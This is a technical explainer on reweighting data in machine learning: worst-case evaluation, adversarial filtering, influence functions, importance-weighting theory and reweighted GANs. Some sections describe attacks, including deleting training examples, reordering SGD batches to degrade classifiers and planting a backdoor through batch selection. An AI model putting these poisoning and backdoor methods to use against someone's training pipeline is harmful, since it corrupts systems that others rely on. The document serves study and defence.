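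Li and colleagues tried the method on satellite photographs that a classifier sorts into 62 kinds of land use. Four networks were right on 59% to 61% of images from the years up to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on these images, 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a network built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. But the CLIP network did best in the worst-case test, which used attributes such as region, year and cloud cover. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. For Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. The worst-case test used no images from the later years, so this is good evidence that the test can improve the choice of a classifier. The evidence comes from only one dataset, though, and the CLIP network also had by far the most training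 data.

A second experiment compared four models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. The worst-case test didn't identify a best model, because a simple linear model did about as well as the others at every group size. But it showed that all four had a much higher loss on the worst 5% of patients, up to six times the average.

### Holding part of the data fixed

Attribute weights may change more than the tester intends. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a diagnostic program would cope if doctors ordered blood tests differently. If the weights can favour any patients who are hard to diagnose, they may select a much older population, and the measured error would not isolate the effect of test ordering. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester name variables whose distribution must stay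 the same. The weights can then favour patients only for how their test orders differ from those of otherwise similar patients.

They applied this reweighting to evaluate a program that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using 10,000 held-out patients from one hospital. They held patient demographics and disease status fixed and let the rate of test orders vary. The program was less accurate in groups where doctors ordered more tests, particularly where test orders were less predictive of illness.

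Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their predictions against a second hospital in the same network. Its patients were similar, but doctors there ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the worst-case groups, an ordering rate of 23% corresponded to a share of 39%. The program's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the accuracy predicted for that share and well inside the 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but they knew the second hospital's ordering rate when they chose the share. Someone testing for an unknown hospital would have predictions for a range of shares and would have to guess which one applied.

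Li and colleagues write that the estimator used in the sepsis study lacks the claimed bias correction and that its proof contains important errors. Until someone settles this, a tester should treat the confidence intervals with caution. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) argues that even moderate settings can produce implausible worst cases. In the sepsis study, for instance, small groups might have almost no link between being ill and being tested, or a negative one, and few hospitals work that way. The paper instead proposes writing the shift as a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as how much more often doctors order a test for each kind of patient, and searching only over those numbers.

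Reweighting cannot show what happens in situations that the data do not contain. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that someone with data only from an emergency department cannot reliably simulate an intensive care unit.

### Searching for the worst group

Recent work tries to find weak groups without a list of attributes. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for error slices in medical images. An error slice is a group of examples that share a recognisable attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, and on which the classifier errs much more often than on examples of the same class that lack the attribute. The method uses reports and other records that accompany the images to describe what each slice's examples have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices with concepts that people can understand, and favours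 small groups with a single cause of failure over large mixed ones. Unlike a list of weights, a description such as "people with rosy cheeks" lets the tester know which new images to collect.

A search for weak groups can find one by chance where none exists. If a classifier errs 8% of the time on every kind of input, and a program splits 2,000 test images at random into 100 groups of 20, the chance that at least one group shows an error of 25% or more is about 84%. The tester therefore has to measure a discovered group's error on examples that were not used to find it. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that results for small patient groups were imprecise even when the groups were named in advance.

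That study also notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups. If the images from one clinic are blurred, every classifier will do badly on them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) offers a partial check. The tester reweights the whole population so that a chosen variable, such as image quality, has the same distribution as in the group. If the weighted performance still differs from the group's actual performance, image quality alone does not explain the gap between the group and the population.

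Weights chosen without regard to a classifier's mistakes can raise or lower the measured error. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) weights test examples by the subtype they appear to belong to, so that large subtypes do not dominate the score. This lowers the score when the small subtypes are harder and raises it when they are easier. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) drew 100,000 random sets of weights for tests of large language models (LLMs). Scores moved by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks. On ANLI, one of the three, the top two models swapped places in about half the draws, while on a set of news articles the ranking almost never changed. Each draw applied the same weights to all models, so the theorem by Hu and colleagues does not apply.

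Tests of language models also average over the worst tail of results. *SHARP* (2026) scores the harm in answers to 901 prompts and averages the worst 5%, about 45 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69 on this measure and Mistral-Large 5.99, although models in the comparison could look similar on average. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) advises against also estimating how quickly the tail thins out. With four models and a standard set of toxic prompts, the shape of the tail added no information beyond the mean and the average of the worst tenth. Either small samples or a convenient choice of where the tail begins could have produced a false finding.

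### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering is reweighting with only two weights. Examples that a chosen classifier gets right get a weight of zero, and those it gets wrong all get the same positive weight. The best-known image dataset made this way is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues published in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites, removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and manually selected those in which people could clearly see the object. The final set has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

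The filter guarantees that ResNet-50 does very badly, so only other networks' scores are informative, because they show whether those networks make the same mistakes. DenseNet-121, a network of the same generation, classified only about 2% of the images correctly. Radford, Kim and colleagues, who introduced CLIP in 2021, reported that it scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A, while a ResNet-101 with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored 2.7%. By 2022 Google's CoCa had reached 90.2% without training on ImageNet's labelled images. ImageNet-A can therefore still test older or smaller networks, but it is no longer hard for the strongest ones.

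The main objection to filtering is that it penalises the classifier used to select the images, and others like it. Suppose classifiers A and B each err on 8 of 100 images and have 4 mistakes in common. If A selects the images, the filtered set contains its 8 mistakes, and A scores 0% while B scores 50%. If B selects them, the scores are reversed, though the two are equally accurate on the full set. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in language tests. The study filtered test sets with 18 different models, and the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which one was used for filtering. A fair comparison leaves out the selecting model and its close relatives.

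Phang and colleagues also found that filtering tends to keep examples on which human annotators disagree. It concentrates wrong labels for a similar reason. Suppose 1% of 10,000 test images have a wrong label and the classifier errs on 5% of the others. The filter keeps the 495 real mistakes and nearly all of the 100 mislabelled images, because the classifier's correct answers on those are probably counted as errors. About 17% of the filtered set then has a wrong label. Exponential weights concentrate on the same images, especially when the classifier is confident in the true label. Before reporting a weighted error, a tester should have people relabel the examples that carry most of the weight. In the 100-example case at $w = 5$, that means checking eight images.

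## Reweighting training data so that the learned classifier errs

Reweighting the training data changes the classifier itself, whereas reweighting the test data changes only its measured error. Someone who controls the training weights can make the classifier err on inputs it would otherwise get right, without changing any image or label. The effect lasts in a simple model but often disappears in a large neural network if training continues long enough.

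### How weights move a decision boundary

Weighted training gives each of the $n$ training examples its own weight $w_i$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) .$$

A weight of 3 adds as much to this sum as three copies of the example.

Suppose two classes overlap, so that inputs that look alike sometimes belong to class 0 and sometimes to class 1. Let $\pi$ be the true probability of class 1 for such an input. With equal weights, the best classifier predicts class 1 when $\pi$ is above 0.5. If class 0 counts four times as much, class 1 has a weight of $\pi$ among these inputs and class 0 a weight of $4(1 - \pi)$. The classifier that minimises the weighted cross-entropy then gives class 1 the probability

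$$q = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 4(1 - \pi)} ,$$

which exceeds 0.5 only if $\pi$ exceeds 0.8. At $\pi = 0.7$, for example, $q$ is 0.37, so the classifier predicts class 0 and is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. For class weights $c_0$ and $c_1$, the threshold is $c_0 / (c_0 + c_1)$.

The increase in error depends on how many inputs lie between the old and new thresholds. If 10% of the data lie there, with an average $\pi$ of 0.65, the overall error rises by $0.10 \times (0.65 - 0.35)$, or 3 percentage points. Where people almost always agree on the label, $\pi$ is close to 0 or 1 and shifting the threshold changes very little.

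Weights can do more harm when the model is too simple for its task. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a linear model fitted to data from a curve. The model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. If crossed sevens have almost no weight, a simple digit classifier can misclassify them while barely increasing its training loss.

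### Estimating the effect of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a single trained model to estimate which training examples matter most for a particular prediction. Testing this directly, by changing the weight of each example in turn and retraining, would take one training run per example. They instead use influence functions, a method from robust statistics that describes how the model's parameters respond to a very small change in one example's weight.

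Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss, and give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. Expanding this condition around $\hat\theta$ and keeping only the terms proportional to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta) ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule turns this into the effect on the loss for a test example:

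$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta) .$$

If $I$ is positive, giving $z$ more weight raises the loss on the test example. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in that loss is $-I/n$.

A simple example is a model with one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean of the data, $H$ is 1, and the influence of $z$ on the mean is $z - \hat\theta$. The values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a mean of 2. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the mean by 8/5, to 0.4, but the true result is 0. With 99 zeros and one 10, it predicts 0.001, and the true result is again 0. The estimate improves as each example's share of the total weight gets smaller.

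Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression on MNIST digits, the two matched closely across the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 across the top 100. This network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining run started from the existing parameters instead of from scratch, which made agreement more likely.

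In another experiment, Koh and Liang caused errors by deleting a few training examples. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the other 21, and a logistic regression trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the parameters would not have revealed the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

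### Where influence estimates fail

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small networks, frequent errors for ResNet-50 and very imprecise estimates on ImageNet. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

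- **Starting point.** The estimate describes a network that continues from its current parameters. A network retrained from scratch can end up at a different minimum.
- **Damping.** To make $H$ invertible, testers usually add a term that in effect penalises large moves away from the current parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original run stopped early, retraining also changes the network by training it for longer.
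- **Linearisation.** The formula treats the response to a weight change as a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Large networks require an approximation of the product with $H^{-1}$.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the mismatch. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the estimates are instead good approximations of how the current network would change if it dropped one example but kept its predictions close to what they are now. The estimates can help to find mislabelled examples, but they do not predict the result of training from scratch on reweighted data.

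Random variation between training runs is another problem. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effect of removing one example was almost invisible in individual runs. It appeared only in averages over very many runs with different starting parameters and data orders.

*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that influence functions can also miss the effect of a group of examples. They add up the effects of single examples, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also identifies this linearity assumption as a concern. Suppose the training set has only two crossed sevens. Removing either one may change little, but removing both could make the classifier fail on all crossed sevens. For a deep network, a tester can use influence estimates to shortlist examples, but then has to retrain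 several times with the new weights to measure the effect.

### Changing only the order of the data

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters at each step to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Only the examples in that batch have any weight in that step, but every example counts once over a full pass through the data, called an epoch. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who controls the order of the examples can damage a classifier without adding or altering any data.

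The order of the batches matters because each step starts from the parameters that the previous steps produced. To a first approximation, an epoch moves the parameters by the sum of the batch gradients, which is the same in any order. The next term in the expansion depends on which batches came earlier and grows with the square of the learning rate (the size of each step). Random ordering keeps this term from pushing the parameters consistently in a harmful direction. The attacker replaces the random order with one based on the examples' losses. An attacker without access to the network can estimate these losses by training a stand-in model on the same batches.

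Shumailov and colleagues tested reordering, which changes only the order of the batches, and reshuffling, which also moves examples between batches. The table gives test accuracy, with ranges covering four ways of arranging the data. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and AGNews is a set of news articles sorted by topic.

| Data | Random order | Reordered batches | Reshuffled examples |
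|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2% to 79.7% | 26.1% to 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5% to 54.0% | 18.0% to 31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4% to 91.8% | 56.5% to 89.2% |

The paper states that reordering lowers accuracy by up to 15%, but its results show a drop of 24 points on CIFAR-100 and almost none on AGNews. The figures for reshuffling come from each run's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was only collecting data. After that, the image classifiers did little better than guessing, which a developer would notice immediately. Reordering is harder to notice because the CIFAR-10 classifiers still reached more than 99% accuracy on their training data.

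An attacker who also selects which clean examples go into each batch can plant a backdoor, so that a certain pattern in the input makes the classifier output a label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, the pattern worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the network and 68% when they did not, compared with 99% for a conventional attack that alters training images. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points.

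All these attacks require control over part of the data supply, such as the storage system or the software that loads the batches. Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers assume a random order but rarely check it. Developers could check it by drawing the order from a recorded random seed and comparing it with a log of the examples that reached the network. Counting how often each example appears would expose repeated or missing data, but not reordering.

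### Why fixed weights fade in large networks

Weights that stay the same throughout training often have less lasting effects. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights. They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project that repeated some of these experiments, reached consistent conclusions.

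The differently weighted networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, and such votes vary less than single runs.

The threshold shift from 0.5 to 0.8 assumed that the classifier learns the true probability $\pi$. A large network can instead fit every training label individually, even where the classes overlap. When a model can classify all its training examples correctly, the data are separable for that model. It can then fit each example without misclassifying another, so there is no trade-off for the weights to change. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels. The network could still fit the data, including the wrong labels,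 and the weights again had little effect.

Many boundaries can separate the same data, and weights might still determine which one the network learns. A one-dimensional case shows why they eventually stop doing so. Put one example of class 0 at $x = 2$ and one of class 1 at $x = 6$. Let the classifier's score be $a(x - t)$, where $t$ is the boundary and $a$ the steepness, and let it predict class 1 when the score is positive. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy for confident predictions, and a weight of 4 on class 0, the total loss is

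$$4 e^{-a(t - 2)} + e^{-a(6 - t)} .$$

For a given $a$, the loss is lowest at

$$t = 4 + \frac{\ln 4}{2a} .$$

At $a = 1$ the boundary is at 4.69, closer to class 1, consistent with the threshold calculation. But once both examples are on the correct side, a larger $a$ lowers both losses whatever their weights, so training keeps increasing $a$. At $a = 10$ the boundary is at 4.07, and it continues toward 4. This midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. It depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

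The same reasoning extends to many dimensions. If an example's score is on the correct side of zero by $m$, its weighted loss is about $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$. A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing $m$ by a fixed 5.5, but the scores grow without limit, so the examples closest to the boundary eventually dominate the loss.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model trained on separable data approaches the maximum-margin boundary under any weights within fixed positive bounds. Convergence can be very slow, since their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Convergence is fastest when the examples nearest the boundary have the most weight, so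 giving hard examples extra weight may bring the classifier to the same boundary sooner.

Xu and colleagues proved a more limited result for neural networks. As regularisation weakens towards zero, the smallest margin approaches the same maximum under all weightings, provided the network meets some conditions, such as having no bias terms. Networks with the same smallest margin can still have different decision boundaries.

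*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as long as they settle at values above zero. This includes many forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which repeatedly shifts weight toward the examples or groups with the highest loss. The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same parameters. In a demonstration with five images of a 0 and one of a 1, equal weights, balanced class weights and a version of DRO all produced the same model.

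These theorems cover linear models and very wide networks that train for a very long time. They don't cover data-ordering attacks, in which an example's weight returns to zero between the training steps that use it.

### When weights keep their effect

In the one-dimensional case, the boundary stays away from the midpoint if something, such as early stopping, keeps $a$ from growing. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the networks trained with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, and some networks took up to 200 on CIFAR-10. So even if the effect of weighting the training data fades in the long run, the weights may still affect a classifier trained for a normal length of time.

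L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, also limits $a$. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the effect. A tester can't predict the resulting shift from the weight ratio alone, because it also depends on the strength of the penalty. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, does not penalise large parameters and did not restore the effect.

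The penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a wide network trained with squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions end up within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from unweighted, unregularised training. With the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left the final model almost unchanged, while with a penalty of 10, models trained with different data weights stayed different.

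Reweighting also had some effect even after 1,000 epochs in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, and they could not explain exactly why.

Another exception is a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential. Zhai and colleagues discuss losses that shrink as a power of the score. If the loss is $1/m$, the total in the one-dimensional case is

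$$\frac{4}{a(t - 2)} + \frac{1}{a(6 - t)} ,$$

which is lowest at $t = 14/3 \approx 4.67$ for every $a$. The boundary then stays closer to class 1 however steep the classifier becomes.

Removing an example gives it a weight of zero, and longer training can't make up for that. Suppose the example of class 1 at 6 is missing and the next one is at 12. The maximum-margin boundary moves from 4 to 7, and the classifier now misclassifies new inputs at 6. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of the cat or dog images, the networks assigned more test images to the larger class. Extra weight on the remaining images of the smaller class did not restore the balance. Deleting examples is therefore a more reliable way to produce a lasting error in a large network than giving them a low weight. An audit of the training data also has to look for missing groups, such as the children deleted from the hospital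 records.

Example weights also have a lasting effect when the model can't separate its training data. Xu and colleagues showed that, in that case, part of a linear model still approaches a maximum-margin solution, while the other part permanently depends on the weights.

### Weights meant to repair a classifier

Developers mostly use training weights to improve a classifier on rare or difficult cases, but the weights' effect can fade here too. Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) usually failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. They suggest collecting more data, starting from a network pretrained on a large dataset, or changing the loss so that small groups get larger margins.

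Adversarial training gives weights more to work with, because perturbed images are much harder to fit than ordinary ones and a network of limited size may have to give some of them up. Instance-reweighted adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big) ,$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains the allowed perturbations. The usual aim is to give more weight to images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT, one such method, bases the weight on how few PGD steps it takes to make the classifier err. MAIL uses margins between predicted probabilities, as does WMMR, the method of Zeng and colleagues.

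Sow and colleagues object that these rules have no firm theoretical basis. Their own method, DONE, trains against the worst-case weights under a KL penalty of strength $r$, which are exponential weights with the loss as the score. Substituting these weights into the objective leaves

$$\min_\theta \; r \ln\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i / r}\right) ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the perturbed version of image $i$. This is a compromise between the average loss and the largest one. For two images with losses of 0.5 and 2.5, the average is 1.5. The formula gives 1.93 at $r = 1$ and 2.43 at $r = 0.1$. Sow and colleagues call the method doubly robust because it prepares the classifier for both the worst perturbations and the worst weights.

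The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10. The three versions of DONE differ in how they compute the training perturbations. AutoAttack combines several attacks that need no tuning and is a harder test than 20-step PGD.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD | PGD, weakest 30% of classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.1% | 49.3% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
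| WMMR | 81.6% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 40.9% |
| MAIL | 83.5% | 55.1% | 37.3% | 44.1% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| DONE-GD | 82.9% | 57.7% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| DONE-PGD | 81.7% | 58.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% |
| DONE-ADAM | 82.3% | 58.5% | 40.4% | 44.2% |

GAIRAT is 5.5 points better than standard adversarial training under PGD but 4.1 points worse under AutoAttack. AutoAttack must have fooled it on at least 13.7% of the test images that PGD failed to fool it on. Much of GAIRAT's apparent gain therefore came from making PGD less effective rather than making the classifier more robust. MAIL and WMMR also do worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

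In the table, DONE-PGD and DONE-ADAM do worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, which contradicts Sow and colleagues' claim that their methods beat all the others on every measure of robustness. DONE-GD leads standard adversarial training by only 0.4 points under AutoAttack, compared with 8.4 under PGD. Results on other datasets are mixed. On the house numbers of SVHN, DONE is 2.1 to 2.9 points better than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, its lead is 1.1 to 2.0 points, and on the traffic signs of GTSRB it is slightly worse.

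The method mainly aims to help the weakest classes, and the reported gains are larger for them than overall. Their accuracy under attack rises from 28.4% to about 40% on CIFAR-10, and from 6.3% to as much as 17.2% on a version with unequal class sizes. But Sow and colleagues measured these gains only with PGD, which overstated the overall improvement, so the gains still need to be tested with AutoAttack.

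## Training a GAN on data reweighted toward errors

Weighting training examples tends to lose its effect on a large classifier, because the classifier can fit every example whatever the weights. The effect lasts longer in a GAN, because the generator learns how often each kind of example occurs, and the weights determine that frequency. If crossed sevens carry half the total weight, a generator that fits the weighted data perfectly produces crossed sevens half the time, however long it trains. Burnel and colleagues used this effect to generate inputs that a classifier gets wrong, without computing the classifier's gradients.

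### From classifier outputs to generated errors

The method works on one class at a time:

1. Collect labelled examples of the class and run the attacked classifier once on each.
2. Give example $i$ a weight $p_i$ that is larger if the classifier does badly on it. The weights add up to 1.
3. Train a Wasserstein GAN on the weighted examples.
4. Generate new examples, with the chosen class as their intended label.
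5. Run the classifier on them and count the errors.

The GAN differs from an ordinary one only in its first term. The critic $D$ now widens the gap

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, D(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] ,$$

where an ordinary Wasserstein GAN would have $1/n$ in place of $p_i$. In practice, a tester can draw each batch of real examples with the probabilities $p_i$ and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

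The classifier scores the real data before the GAN is trained and is not used during training. A dataset of 10,000 examples therefore needs 10,000 queries, whereas the latent search by Zhao and colleagues could need 800,000 for a single image. The drawback is that the generator is rewarded only for resembling data that already fooled the classifier, not for fooling it. If the generator matches the weighted data exactly, its success rate equals the classifier's error rate on that weighted data, which the tester can compute before training the GAN.

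### Uniform, hard and soft weights

Burnel and colleagues compare three kinds of weights. Uniform weights give an ordinary GAN, which is not trained to favour errors. Hard weights keep only the misclassified examples. Soft weights keep every example but favour those the classifier does badly on. The table shows these weights for the five sevens from the first section, of which the classifier misclassifies only E.

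| Example | Probability on "7" | Uniform | Hard | Soft, $w = 5$ | Soft, $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.028 | under 0.001 |
| B, plain | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.036 | under 0.001 |
| C, plain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | under 0.001 |
| D, plain | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.002 |
| E, crossed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.717 | 0.997 |
| Effective sample size | | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

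Burnel and colleagues prefer soft weights because GANs need a lot of data, and hard weights leave very little to learn from when the classifier is accurate. Their formula for hard weights, which rounds $1 - c(x)$ to 0 or 1, can also count correct predictions as errors. If the classifier's output $c(x)$ is the probability of the correct label, an example with a probability of 0.4 counts as an error, even though 0.4 may well be the highest probability when there are many labels. It is safer to compare the predicted label with the true one.

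The formula for soft weights is harder to interpret. Burnel and colleagues multiply a vector $x$, which they call "our prediction vector", by a constant $w$ and apply a softmax. Taken literally, $x$ is the classifier's output for one example, so the formula would weight labels rather than examples. If $x$ instead lists the probability of the correct label for each example, the largest weights go to the examples that are easiest for the classifier, which is the opposite of what they intend.

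We interpret $x_j$ as 1 minus the probability of the correct label for example $j$, and apply the softmax across all examples of the class. This gives the exponential weights derived earlier for test data.

Burnel and colleagues call $w$ a temperature, but it is an inverse temperature. A softmax with a temperature divides the scores by it, so a high temperature evens out the weights. Here $w$ multiplies the scores, so raising it concentrates the weight on fewer examples, which is closer to hard weighting.

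### The hyperspectral test

A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands of light, so each pixel is a spectrum, a list of brightness values that can identify the material on the ground. Burnel and colleagues used images of the University of Houston campus and its surroundings, with 48 bands from 380 to 1,050 nanometres and one pixel per metre. The classifier they attacked takes one spectrum and returns a probability for each type of ground cover, and it was right only 52% of the time overall.

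They generated spectra for three classes, setting $w = 20$ for healthy grass. The generator and critic used one-dimensional convolutions, which process neighbouring bands together, so that a generated spectrum would vary smoothly from band to band. The success rate is the share of generated spectra that the classifier did not assign to the intended class. They report its mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

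| Class | Base error rate | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy grass | 18% | 66% ± 6 | 48 points |
| Cars | 61% | 81% ± 5 | 20 points |
| Crosswalks | 95% | 99% ± 0.9 | 4 points |

Crosswalks show the smallest gain, even though their 99% error rate is the highest. The classifier already misread 95% of real crosswalk spectra, so an ordinary GAN that imitated them faithfully would have reached about 95% without weighting, and the weights could have added at most five points. Crosswalks are therefore almost useless for testing the method, and healthy grass gives the best evidence that it has an effect.

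Burnel and colleagues note that success falls as the classifier's accuracy rises, and attribute this to the GAN having fewer errors to learn from. The number of errors does matter, but the classifier's base error rates alone would put the classes in the same order. Separating the two effects requires a control GAN with uniform weights, trained with the same networks on the same data. The table of success rates has no such control, so some of the 48 points for healthy grass may come from generator faults unrelated to the weights.

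The base error rate for healthy grass is uncertain. Burnel and colleagues give the classifier's accuracy on this class as 82% "on the whole dataset", but as 88.77% when they discuss a map of its predictions on the original image, and they don't explain the difference. With the second figure, the base error rate is about 11% and the gain rises to 55 points.

It is also odd that $w = 20$ gave only 66%. If all the misclassified grass spectra had one score and all the correctly classified ones another, a gap of 0.11 between the two scores would put 66% of the weight on the errors, and a gap of 0.3 would put 99% on them. So either the classifier's probabilities were unusually close together, or the generated spectra were misclassified much less often than the weighted data, or the softmax worked differently from the reading above. The weighted error of the training data would help distinguish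 these explanations, so anyone who uses the method should report it with the success rate.

### Does a generated spectrum still show grass?

People can look at a generated digit and name it, but few could recognise grass from a list of 48 numbers. Burnel and colleagues therefore plotted the mean and standard deviation in each band for real healthy grass, generated grass, and the two classes the classifier most often chose for the generated spectra, evergreen trees and stressed grass. The generated spectra were closer to real healthy grass than to either of those classes. For cars and crosswalks, they made the same comparison with the class the classifier chose most often.

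This would catch a generator that simply produced trees. But a collection can match the mean and standard deviation in every band without containing a single plausible spectrum. For example, suppose a material has two bands, and half its real spectra are (0.2, 0.2) and half are (0.6, 0.6). A generator that makes only (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2), in equal numbers, matches the real mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.2 in both bands, but none of its spectra occur in the real data. Correlations between bands would reveal the mismatch, so a tester should compare those too, and measure the distance from each generated spectrum to its nearest real neighbours.

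The plotted averages may also reflect a selection effect. For the map, Burnel and colleagues replaced each real grass pixel with the closest generated spectrum. If the averages come from those replacements, they describe only the most grass-like part of the output. The team planned further tests with photo-interpreters, specialists who read aerial images.

They also adapted the latent search by Song and colleagues to the same data and judged its results worse. The search produced a noisy spectrum for healthy grass and unrealistic spectra for crosswalks. For cars, it found no adversarial example in 100 runs of 10,000 steps. The car result suggests a problem with the adapted version, so it is weak evidence against the search method itself. The classifier misclassifies 61% of real car spectra, and it should misclassify about as many from an accurate generator even without a search.

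### ARWGAN and its transfer between classifiers

*Generating natural adversarial Remote Sensing Images* (Burnel, Fatras and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from single spectra to aerial photographs. Fatras describes the experiments in a chapter of the same title in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Transport and Deep Learning* (2021), where he calls the method ARWGAN, for adversarial reweighting WGAN. ARWGAN keeps the softmax weights and adds a generator that edits part of an existing image. When errors are scarce, it starts from an ordinary GAN.

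Fatras also tested whether the generated data fool classifiers that were not used to set the weights. He trained one generator against each of three classifiers and tested 1,000 samples from each generator on all three classifiers, repeating this ten times.

| Generator trained against | Fools A | Fools B | Fools C | Fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 89.7% | 93.7% | 84.1% | 77.8% |
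| Classifier B | 78.8% | 89.3% | 81.5% | 67.5% |
| Classifier C | 73.0% | 83.4% | 90.7% | 68.7% |

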